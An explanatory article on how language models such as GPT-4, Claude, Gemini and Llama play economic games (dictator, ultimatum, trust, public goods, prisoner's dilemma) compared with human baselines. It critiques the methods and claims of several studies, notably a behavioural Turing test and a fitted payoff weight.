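# How language models cooperate, share, trust and deceive in economic games, compared with people

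## The games and how people play them

An economic game is a short decision task with stated rules and payoffs that economists use to measure how people treat one another when money is involved. Since 2023, researchers have given language models the same tasks and compared their choices with those of as many as 88,595 human players. Do the models share, trust, cooperate and deceive as people do, and does their play predict how they will act outside a game?

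Answering both questions requires knowing something about how people play. For each game, economists can work out what players would do if they cared only about their own earnings and expected everyone else to be the same. Real players depart from this selfish prediction in all of the games below. Most of the departures are prosocial, meaning that players benefit others at a cost to themselves, whatever their motive. The typical human result is the human baseline against which a model is compared. The most reliable baselines come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate experiments.

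### Dividing a sum: the dictator and ultimatum games

The dictator game involves a single decision. One player, the dictator, receives an endowment (the sum a player starts with) and chooses how much of it, if any, to give to a recipient, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred experiments from 25 years and found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average.

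Dictators give 28 per cent on average, but the typical dictator does not give that amount. About 36 per cent give nothing, roughly one in six gives exactly half, and a few give everything. Those who give something give a little over 40 per cent on average. Engel therefore tried hurdle models, which treat the decision whether to give as separate from the decision how much to give. A language model that gave 28 per cent in every session would match the human mean exactly, but it would resemble neither the many people who keep everything nor the many who split evenly.

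The rules affect how people play even this simple game. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, found that the results hold up with one important exception. In some experiments, the dictator can take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel had found that this option made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it made a sizeable one.

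The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers the other player, the responder, a share of the sum. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the responder rejects, both receive nothing. The prediction for selfish players comes from backward induction, which means solving a game from the last decision back to the first. The responder decides last and accepts any positive amount, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer can foresee this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

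In practice, people usually offer well above the minimum, and responders sometimes reject low offers. In the first ultimatum experiment, which Güth and two colleagues ran in 1982, proposers offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent, with responders rejecting 16.2 per cent of offers. Responders tend to regard offers below a fifth to a third of the sum as unfair, and many would rather lose the money than accept them.

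For this reason a high offer is weak evidence of generosity. A proposer may offer 40 per cent because they like fair splits, but a selfish proposer who expects responders to punish low offers has good reason to offer the same. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, and the average offer is about twelve percentage points lower. That gap only roughly indicates how much of the ultimatum offer comes from fear of refusal, because the two averages come from different experiments with different players.

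Average offers vary widely between studies, and rejection rates vary even more. Among the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues cite, 21 participants in Peru offered an average of 26 per cent of 160 dollars, while 11 in Japan offered an average of 51 per cent of 50 dollars. Both groups are tiny, so these extremes deserve little weight. Oosterbeek and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation of their meta-analysis, which treats each experiment in each place as a single data point because most papers had not published how much individual offers varied. The 40.4 per cent figure is therefore an average of averages, and it doesn't show whether everyone in a group offers about 40 per cent or most offer half and a minority offers very little.

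### Trust

The trust game has two roles, an investor and a trustee. The investor receives an endowment and chooses how much of it to send to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much of the enlarged sum to return. Backward induction predicts that a selfish trustee will return nothing, so an investor who foresees this will send nothing, and both will forgo the gain from the multiplication.

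Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised the trust game in 1995. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compares 25 models over 38 games and reports that people send about 50 per cent of their endowment on average and return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount.

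If an investor sends 5 of their 10 dollars, the trustee receives 15 and, at the average rate, returns 5.55. The investor ends with 10.55 dollars, barely more than if they had kept the original 10. With a multiplier of three, an investor breaks even when the trustee returns one third, and human trustees return only slightly more than that on average. Trusting strangers in the laboratory is therefore close to a fair bet on average, but an individual investor can lose the whole amount sent because some trustees return nothing.

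Choices in the two roles also measure different things. An investor may send money out of generosity, confidence in the trustee or a taste for gambling, and the amount alone does not reveal the motive. The trustee already has the money and faces no uncertainty in deciding how much to return. Returning any of it is a cost, as giving is for a dictator, but the trustee also has a favour to repay.

### Public goods

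In the public-goods game, the conflict is between one player and a group. Each member receives an endowment and decides how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in.

Suppose four players have 20 dollars each, and every player receives half of whatever the pot contains. (The experimenter is in effect doubling the pot and splitting it four ways.) If player *i* contributes *c*, that player ends with

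20 − *c* + 0.5 × (total contributions of all four).

Every dollar contributed costs its giver a dollar and brings back 50 cents, so the giver is 50 cents worse off whatever the others do. The same dollar also brings 50 cents to each of the other three, which makes 2 dollars for the group as a whole. If every player gives either all 20 dollars or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
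| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40 | – | 160 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 140 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

The group earns the most when all four players contribute everything, which doubles each player's endowment. But if one player free rides while the other three contribute, the free rider ends with 50 dollars and the others with 30. In any row of the table, a contributor gains 10 dollars by switching to free riding, so selfish players are predicted to contribute nothing and stay at 20 dollars each. The same structure holds whenever a contributed dollar returns less than one dollar to the giver but more than one dollar to the group. MobLab's *Linear Public Goods*, a guide to a classroom version about a water purification project, describes the game in these terms.

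People contribute an average of 37.7 per cent of their endowment, according to the meta-analytic figure that Affonso uses. In a pooled analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, people contributed more when each contributed dollar returned more to the giver, when the players could talk, when the same people stayed together for the whole session and when the instructions presented contributing positively. They contributed less when they started with unequal endowments or had played before.

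Much of the variation between people seems to come from what they expect of the other players. Chaudhuri (2011), surveying the experiments since 1995, describes many participants as conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect a higher average contribution from the group. A low contribution can therefore reflect pessimism about the group as easily as greed. This matters for language models too, because a researcher has to read a model's reasoning as well as its contribution to know what its text implied about the other players.

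### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two options. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version Affonso gave to language models, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of nothing against a defector), so two selfish players both defect and earn 1 point each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

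Researchers summarise play by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player chooses the option that helps the pair but lowers its own payoff. Affonso puts the human average at about 37 per cent in one-shot games, in which two players meet only once. The rate varies a good deal with the payoffs. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel 2018) examined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated two reasons to defect, risk and temptation. An earlier working paper of the same title (Mengel 2015) defined risk as the percentage a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation as the percentage a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. With Affonso's payoffs, a player facing a defector gets one point for defecting and none for cooperating, while a player facing a cooperator gets five points for defecting and three for cooperating.

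Mengel found that risk best explains why cooperation rates differ between one-shot games, and that temptation matters little there. Her example, in LSE Business Review, is the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A player who splits when the other steals gets nothing, but would also have got nothing by stealing, so cooperation carries no risk in her sense. The temptation to steal is large, yet contestants cooperate at surprisingly high rates. On this reading, fear of exploitation keeps more people from cooperating with a stranger than greed does.

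In a repeated game, the same partners play several rounds, so each can reward or punish the other for earlier choices. This can give even selfish players a reason to cooperate, unless everyone knows which round is last. In that case, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round. In the last round of a ten-round game, cooperating can't influence any later round, so both players defect. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating won't bring any later benefit and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

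Each step of that chain needs a strong assumption. A player must be sure that the partner is selfish and will reason the same way, and that the partner is equally sure of them. If there is some doubt about this, even a selfish player can gain by cooperating early to build a reputation as a cooperator, then defecting near the end. Kreps and colleagues worked out this equilibrium, which Affonso uses to interpret how some of the models play. The chain also cannot start if nobody knows which round is the last.

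People cooperate less as the end of a finitely repeated game approaches. According to Affonso, the cooperation rate in the final round is typically between 10 and 20 per cent. That is well below the 37 per cent for one-shot games, but above the zero that backward induction predicts. Mengel found that temptation, rather than risk, best explains the differences in cooperation in these repeated games.

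A human cooperation rate means little unless the reader knows the game's payoffs and the round in which it was measured. Affonso compares the models' rates, which come from games of several rounds, with the human average for one-shot games, so the comparison is only rough. His last-round comparison is fairer because both the human and model rates come from finitely repeated games.

### Messages

The sender-receiver game measures honesty and, unlike the games so far, requires a player to communicate. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) describes a version in which the experimenter tells the sender a fact, such as the result of a die roll, and the sender reports a result to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then guesses the true result. The money is divided according to Option A if the guess is correct and Option B if it is wrong. Only the sender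 knows what the two options pay.

Suppose Option A pays the sender 10 dollars and the receiver 20, and Option B pays the reverse. The sender's message is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send and commits neither player to anything. A selfish sender who expects the receiver to believe the message will report a false number and collect 20 dollars. Many people don't lie, however. Capraro found that 36 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women stayed honest when a lie would have benefited them at the receiver's expense.

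A sender who expects the receiver to disbelieve a message can deceive by telling the truth, and the experimenter will record the choice as honest. Some researchers therefore use a variant in which the receiver makes no decision and the payment depends only on whether the sender lied. This variant measures lying more cleanly, but it no longer measures whether the sender can judge what another person will believe.

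### Why the baselines move

Students supply much of the human data. Of the 75 ultimatum results in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, 64 per cent came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. People who have been taught the prediction that players will act selfishly may take it for the right answer. Some of the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues review found that economists play differently, but another did not, and their own analysis showed no significant effect on offers. In trust games, student trustees return less than others, so a baseline from a university laboratory may understate how much people in general give back.

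Raising the stakes changes ultimatum offers surprisingly little. The share offered falls by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum in the data, a tiny fraction of a country's yearly income per head, and the largest, more than a sixth of it. Responders reject less often when more is at stake, since refusing a fifth of a large sum means giving up more money. *Trust games* reports that investors sent less when the experimenter paid out at random instead of paying everyone, and less when they played with a simulated partner. The finding about simulated partners is directly relevant to any experiment in which people play with a machine.

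Repeated play can raise or lower what people give, depending on whether they keep the same partners. People who keep the same partners have a reason to build trust, and groups that stay together contribute more to public goods. Playing again with strangers mainly teaches people the game, and experience tends to lower both ultimatum offers and public-goods contributions. Part of the decline in contributions is probably due to conditional cooperators, who start with some hope, meet a few free riders, and cut their own contributions to match.

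In *Cultures of Kindness*, an early version of their trust-game analysis covering 84 games, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40 per cent of the variance in trust and 30 per cent of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in the experimental protocol. A difference in procedure, rather than in kindness, could therefore account for a ten-point gap between a model's average and a human average.

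### How a language model plays

Researchers put the rules and payoffs of a game in a text prompt, and a program extracts the choice from the model's reply. In a repeated game, the prompt also lists what both players did in earlier rounds. In round 7 of a ten-round dilemma, for example, Affonso's prompt gives the points for each combination of choices and the record of the first six rounds, and the model chooses between "Option J" and "Option F". He used neutral labels, which he shuffled, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not steer the answer. The other player may be a different model, a copy of the same model, or a fixed opponent, which is a program that follows one rule, such as tit-for-tat (copy the other player's last move). Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, researchers run the session many times and report averages.

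A human cooperation rate of 37 per cent in a one-shot game summarises the decisions of many people who each chose once, whereas the same rate for a model summarises many choices by one system. The model's points also usually have no cash value. Oosterbeek and colleagues left experiments with hypothetical money out of their meta-analysis because they wanted to study behaviour with cash at stake, and most sessions with models would be excluded for the same reason.

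The prompt can also describe the player. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and had it play ten game roles. They adjusted the profiles until the model's choices matched those of 78,657 people. Three traits, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, were enough to closely match the human distributions, and the profiles that best fitted individual players fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. They aimed to describe people, and they warn that a good fit does not establish why people chose as they did. Their method also relies on the fact that changing a few words can make the same model play very differently, so a researcher who wants to know how a model plays by default has to decide first what to write about the player in the prompt.

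## The view that language models are more cooperative than people

One view is that language models treat other players better than people do, by giving more away, returning more of what they receive and cooperating more often. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for it. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from March 2023 that much newer ones have since replaced. The preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023), has a long supplement with results for each game. These results support some of the paper's claims much better than others.

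### How the study worked

The human data came from MobLab, a platform teachers use to run economic games in class. The data cover 88,595 people in 59 countries who played the games between 2015 and 2023. Most were college or high-school students, and more than half of the recorded sessions took place in the United States.

Mei and colleagues gave both models the same instructions in text form. In the dictator game, for example, the prompt told the model that it was paired with another player, that its role was to divide 100 dollars and that the other player would simply receive its choice. The only text before this was OpenAI's standard instruction, "You are a helpful assistant." Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, except in two games that had more (90 for the prisoner's dilemma). The models received no money and only had to say how they would play, which is an obvious weakness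 if choices are meaningful only when something is at stake.

The six games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma and the bomb risk game. The public-goods game used the same numbers as the four-player example in the previous section. In the bomb risk game, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns a point, but one hides a bomb that wipes out all the player's points. Opening *k* boxes earns *k* × (100 − *k*)/100 points on average, which is highest at 50 boxes. The player has no partner, so the game measures only attitudes to risk.

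### What the models did

These are the average choices in the five decisions that are easiest to compare:

| Decision | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator: given away, of $100 | $25.70 | $35.20 | $50.00 |
| Investor: sent, of $100 | $43.70 | $36.30 | $46.10 |
| Trustee: returned, of $150 | $59.20 | $112.50 | $89.20 |
| Public goods: contributed, of $20 | $9.00 | $11.20 | $10.30 |
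| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in round 1 | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

Several of these averages are calculated from payoffs in the supplement. In the trust game, the two players' joint payoff is 100 dollars plus twice the amount sent, so a joint payoff of 192.14 dollars means that GPT-4 sent about 46 dollars. The students gave and returned about as much as people do in the meta-analyses, sent a little less and contributed somewhat more, so an unusually selfish comparison group does not explain the gaps.

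GPT-4 differed most clearly from people in the dictator game, where it gave away exactly 50 dollars in every session. GPT-3.5 gave between 20 and 80 dollars, most often 30. Neither model ever kept everything, although many students did. Both models were also generous as the trustee. When a 50-dollar investment was tripled to 150, GPT-4 usually returned 100, the original investment plus half the profit, and otherwise returned 75, half the total. GPT-3.5 was even more generous and returned the full 150 in a few sessions.

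GPT-4 also proposed an equal split every time in the ultimatum game, but there this is poor evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who knew the responders would have offered much the same. Each student responder stated the lowest offer they would accept, and many asked for a lot. When Mei and colleagues paired the students' choices at random, proposer and responder together earned an average of only 68.70 dollars out of 100, so nearly a third of offers failed. An even split would fail only about 8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 would earn 45.98 dollars on average by proposing it, compared with 33.51 for the average student.

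As responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as 1 dollar, with a second cluster of answers at 50. Fewer than a fifth of the students would accept 1 dollar. Backward induction prescribes accepting any positive offer, but doing so also benefits the proposer, so GPT-4's answer could equally come from self-interest or good nature. GPT-3.5's answers centred on 30 dollars.

Results from the investor's role support the view least. Mei and colleagues write in the caption to their chart that both chatbots invested more than people, but the payoffs they report show that GPT-3.5 sent less than the students did and GPT-4 sent only about two dollars more. The paid web version of ChatGPT, which they describe as otherwise close to GPT-4, sent just 19.60 dollars on average. In the public goods game, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most often contributed half, which was one or two dollars more than the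 students contributed.

The models cooperated much more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, but they also responded to their partner's moves. When the other player defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had begun with cooperation switched to defection in the second. In the third round, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in 25 of 30 sessions, even though its partner had defected again and tit-for-tat would have kept defecting. After the partner cooperated in rounds three and four, GPT-4 still cooperated in 25 of 30 sessions in the fifth and last round. People usually cooperate much less by the end of such a game, though GPT-4's partners followed a script.

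The bomb risk game is evidence that the models did not give money away simply because they could not work out how to keep it. In that game, where nobody else had a stake, both models most often opened exactly 50 boxes, the choice with the highest expected earnings. They were not reliable (GPT-4 opened 99 boxes in 13.8 per cent of sessions, which almost always loses everything). Mei and colleagues know of no evidence that OpenAI trained either model to behave in a particular way in these games.

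The size of the effect depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5's average gift in the dictator game rose from 35 to 46 dollars when the prompt asked it to explain its choice, and to 42 when the prompt mentioned a game host handing over the money. GPT-4 still split the money equally in both cases. But as the responder in the ultimatum game, it mostly accepted 1 dollar when the prompt cast it as a mathematician and mostly demanded 50 when cast as a legislator. Both models also sent more as investors if they had played the trustee first. People respond to framing and experience too, but Mei and colleagues did not test the same variations on people. They call this part of their work "far from systematic".

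### The behavioural Turing test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell it from a person. Mei and colleagues replaced the interrogator with a calculation. For each role in each game, they:

1. drew one choice at random from the model's sessions and one from the human players;
2. looked up how common each choice was among the human players;
3. counted a win for the model if its choice was the more common, a loss if the person's was, and a tie if the two were equally common, usually because both players had chosen the same thing;
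4. repeated this 10,000 times and compared the result with what happens when both choices come from people.

Averaged over all the games, two randomly chosen people each win 39.5 per cent of these comparisons, and the rest are ties. By this standard GPT-4 passes the test, winning 45.2 per cent of its comparisons and losing 31.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 fails it, winning 30.0 per cent and losing 45.3 per cent.

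GPT-4 can beat real people at this test because common choices score higher. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 54.9 per cent of the students defected, so a program that always defected would tie with every defector and beat every cooperator. GPT-4 nearly always cooperated, so it won only 3.8 per cent of its comparisons in that game and lost 50.3 per cent. The finding that GPT-4 is "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" therefore does not support the claim that it is nicer than people. The two partly conflict, because GPT-4 passes where it makes a popular choice, such as an even offer in the ultimatum game, and looks unusually kind where it makes a less popular one.

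A footnote in the paper describes a stricter judge, who knows how the model tends to play as well as how people do. A model that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every comparison in the published test, but this judge would pick it out because it lacks the variation found among people. In the dictator game, the rate of ties implies that about a fifth of the students gave exactly 50 dollars, while GPT-4 always did. Given one student and one GPT-4 session, the stricter judge would know which was which in about four pairs out of five, and would have to guess only when the student also gave 50. Mei and colleagues preferred their own version because Turing's interrogator has no prior knowledge of the machine, which is a fair reading of Turing. However, passing their version shows only that single choices look typical, and a model can pass without reproducing the spread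 of human behaviour.

### Do the models weigh both players equally?

The paper's other general claim is that the chatbots act as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. It rests on a fitted payoff function:

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

The preference weight *b* is 1 for a purely selfish player, 0 for a selfless one and 0.5 for a player who values their own payoff and the other player's equally. For each value of *b* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, Mei and colleagues calculated the highest score a player could expect against the students. They then measured how far the player's choices fell short of that score, as a proportion, and averaged the squared shortfalls. This average was lowest at *b* = 0.5 for both chatbots and at *b* = 0.6 for people.

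The data rule out a purely selfish or purely selfless player, but they barely distinguish a weight of *b* = 0.5 from one of 0.6. For people, the average error is 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. Each chatbot's errors at those two weights are the same to two decimal places.

The function itself is also flawed, because no value of *b* singles out the equal split that GPT-4 made 30 times out of 30 in the dictator game. The two payoffs in that game always add up to 100 dollars. With *b* = 0.5, an even split scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50, and keeping everything scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Every other split also scores 50, so the function fits any dictator perfectly, including one who gives nothing. The students' error at *b* = 0.5 is therefore 0.00, the same as GPT-4's. If *b* is even slightly above 0.5, keeping everything scores highest, and if it is slightly below, giving everything away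 does.

The trustee also divides a fixed sum, so every split is equally good at *b* = 0.5 there too. The public goods game has four players, so the result depends on who counts as the partner. The supplement reports an average gain of 8.39 dollars for GPT-4, 9.69 for its partner and 37.45 for the group. Since 8.39 + 3 × 9.69 comes to 37.46, the "partner" must be one other member, not all three. A contributed dollar costs its giver 50 cents and brings that member 50 cents, so every contribution is again equally good at *b* = 0.5. If Mei and colleagues had counted all three other members, the dollar would have brought them 1.50, and the best choice at *b* = 0.5 would have been to contribute all 20 dollars, whereas both models usually contributed 10.

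In three of the seven decisions with a partner, then, *b* = 0.5 cannot fail. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights ignore how a total is divided, and they offer a second version that uses square roots:

(*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)²

Because a square root grows more slowly as the payoff rises, a dollar counts for more with the player who has less. In the dictator game, the best split now satisfies

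amount given ÷ amount kept = ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*)².

With *b* = 0.5 the ratio is 1, which gives a 50/50 split, as GPT-4 chose. With *b* = 0.6 the ratio is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 0.44, so the dictator gives away about 31 dollars and keeps 69. The students gave away 26 dollars on average. Using this version and a different statistical method, Mei and colleagues estimated the weight for the dictator game alone at 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for people. This is much better evidence that the models were less selfish than the students, although no single weight can describe a group that varied so much.

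The trust game is harder to reconcile with this function. With linear weights and *b* = 0.5, only the joint payoff matters. It is 100 dollars if the investor sends nothing, 200 if they send 50 and 300 if they send everything, so sending everything maximises the function. GPT-4 usually sent 50 and apparently never more. Using square roots instead does not help much, because the students returned about 39 per cent of the tripled sum. If that share holds for every amount sent, each extra dollar sent raises the expected payoff of both players. Something else must explain why GPT-4 did not send more, perhaps caution about what the trustee would do.

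A simpler rule, choosing the middle of the range, also fits GPT-4's choices well. GPT-4 most often chose half as dictator, proposer and investor, in the public goods game, and in the bomb risk game, where its choice affected no one else. In the dictator game the midpoint is also the fair split, so the two explanations predict the same choice. The rule cannot explain why GPT-4 usually returned two thirds as trustee, or what it chose in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no midpoint.

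The weight *b* predicts when a player will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 400 dollars each and two defectors 300 each, while a lone defector got 700 and the cooperator nothing. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 400 and defecting scores 700 × *b*. Against a defector, cooperating scores 700 × (1 − *b*) and defecting scores 300. In both cases cooperating is better if *b* is below 4/7, or about 0.57. A player with a weight of 0.5 should therefore cooperate and one with a weight of 0.6 should defect, which is consistent with cooperation rates of 91.7 per cent for GPT-4 and 45.1 per cent for the students. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a purely selfish weight of 1 fitted people best, and it fitted the models at least as well as any other. A single *b* averaged over all of these games is a rough summary of how the models played, and it would be a mistake to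 treat it as an objective that they pursue.

### Other studies that found the same

Several smaller studies had already suggested that language models are more cooperative than people. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was fairer than human participants in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people, according to Teo (2026) in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*.

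Two early experiments tried to give a model real incentives. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2022) found that an OpenAI model playing the trust game trusted humans more often when the incentives were real than when the choice was hypothetical. If that held generally, experiments without real incentives would understate how trusting a model is. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023) reports that the most advanced model tested maximised its own payoff in 92 per cent of trials when no one else was involved, but shared at roughly human rates in the dictator game. This strengthens the case that such models share even though they know how to maximise their own payoff. However, the model was no more generous than people, and it gave substantially less to the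 human experimenter or a charity than to other AI systems.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The researchers first checked that the models understood the game by asking questions such as what the lowest possible payoff was or what a player had done in round 5. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which varied from one game to the next. Because they never responded to the model's moves, cooperating always earned the model fewer points than defecting, though it could learn this only from the record of play.

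Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than the human players described in earlier research, and they were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3, the newest of the three models, exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated, which Fontana and colleagues consider closer to human play. The paper's title therefore fits only two of the models. The earlier experiments with people also used different rules, so this comparison is less direct than the one with the MobLab students.

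The broadest support for this view comes from *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team. They ran the six games on models from five developers, as they stood in July 2024, and collected 50 valid answers per game from each. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated every time, GPT-4o in 94 per cent of sessions and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 60 per cent. All five cooperated more often than the students, who did so 45.1 per cent of the time. Most of the models split the money equally in the dictator game and contributed half in the public goods game. The fitted weight was again 0.5 for the models and 0.6 for people.

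This shows that the pattern was not limited to OpenAI's models in mid-2024. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Xie and colleagues reused the first study's prompts, human data and payoff function, along with any faults in them. They also found that Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved in ways that are hard to describe as a stable preference. It often split the money evenly as dictator, but in many sessions as ultimatum proposer it offered the other player 90 dollars or more, which is more than fairness or fear of rejection would require. The model would make the same offers if it had confused its own share with the other player's.

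In addition to the Turing test, Xie and colleagues compared whole distributions of choices, measuring how far one set would have to shift to match another. All five leading models were between 20 and 24 units from the students, while Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 units from each other. GPT-3.5 came closest to people among all the versions they tested, probably because its answers varied most, although it had failed the earlier test of looking like a typical person.

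*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with people in an experiment, who cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated more than people in both conditions, and their cooperation rates either hardly changed between conditions or moved in the opposite direction from people's. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds of each condition. However, the prompt listed the cooperative option first, so a model that simply favoured the first option would also cooperate every time, and these high rates may have little to do with the partner. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

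Teo lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds the direction of the differences "strikingly consistent", with models "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. "Nash-converging" means closer to the play predicted for selfish players, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the opposite of cooperative. A category that includes both would look consistent almost whatever the studies found. Teo worked largely from abstracts and could seldom establish how large the differences were, but his list does suggest that early studies of bargaining and cooperation mostly found models kinder than people.

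### What supporters conclude from it

Mei and colleagues see the differences from people as good news, and suggest that a model which acts more altruistically may suit work in negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. In *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), a news item from the University of Michigan's School of Information, Mei calls the results "more optimistic than concerning" and says they could increase people's trust in using ChatGPT for such tasks. Jackson, a coauthor, was more cautious, telling the Santa Fe Institute that the earlier people learn where to expect good and bad things from AI, the better they can steer it.

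These games are limited evidence of how a language model would negotiate. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 would earn 205 dollars on average against a randomly chosen student, and the student would earn 531. Two students paired at random would earn 345 each. GPT-4's generosity benefits the other player, so a client whose money was at stake might well prefer to have a student bargain for them. None of the six games includes a client, or a mediator settling a dispute between two other people.

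The human players were students, and the researchers tested two versions of one company's chatbot at one moment, so they present the results as an illustration of a method and warn against treating them as broadly representative. Some later models cooperate far less, which supports that warning. The researchers also worry about how little each model's behavior varied. A single person might be just as predictable if asked the same question 30 times, but no single person advises or bargains with millions of others. If very many users rely on one chatbot, its habits replace a wide range of human ones. Mei told UMSI that this narrowness limits chatbots' usefulness in product design, policymaking and education, where the diversity of what people want matters most.

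## The view that cooperativeness depends on the developer and the model version

A second view is that language models differ too much from one another for anyone to say whether, as a group, they are more cooperative than people. A finding about GPT-4 may therefore not hold for other models, including its successor.

The main evidence is Affonso's study of 25 models from seven developers, published in April 2026. The models played much alike in games of coordination and competition. In coordination games, for example, every model matched its partner's choice in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds. In cooperation games, however, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The unweighted average of the 25 rates is 39 per cent, very close to the human rate of 37 per cent, but the models vary so much that the average is a poor guide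 to any particular one.

### Two experiments in one

Affonso reports two experiments. In the first, 16 mostly cheap models played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed opponents, with five sessions planned for each pairing in each game. In the second, nine stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google played only against fixed opponents, with one session per combination, because each session cost 10 to 30 times as much.

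The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed opponents. They included programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random, as well as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects, after which it always defects.

The headline cooperation rate is an average over ten games: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public-goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. The paper's opening figure mislabels this average as a prisoner's dilemma rate. It is also unclear what counts as cooperating in the bar game.

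The paper gives round-by-round rates, in per cent, for nine models:

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
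| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

### Changes from one version to the next

OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation. Their cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. In the even smaller Nano line, it fell from 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, rising from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for 3 Flash. All of these models were in the first experiment, so they faced broadly the same opponents.

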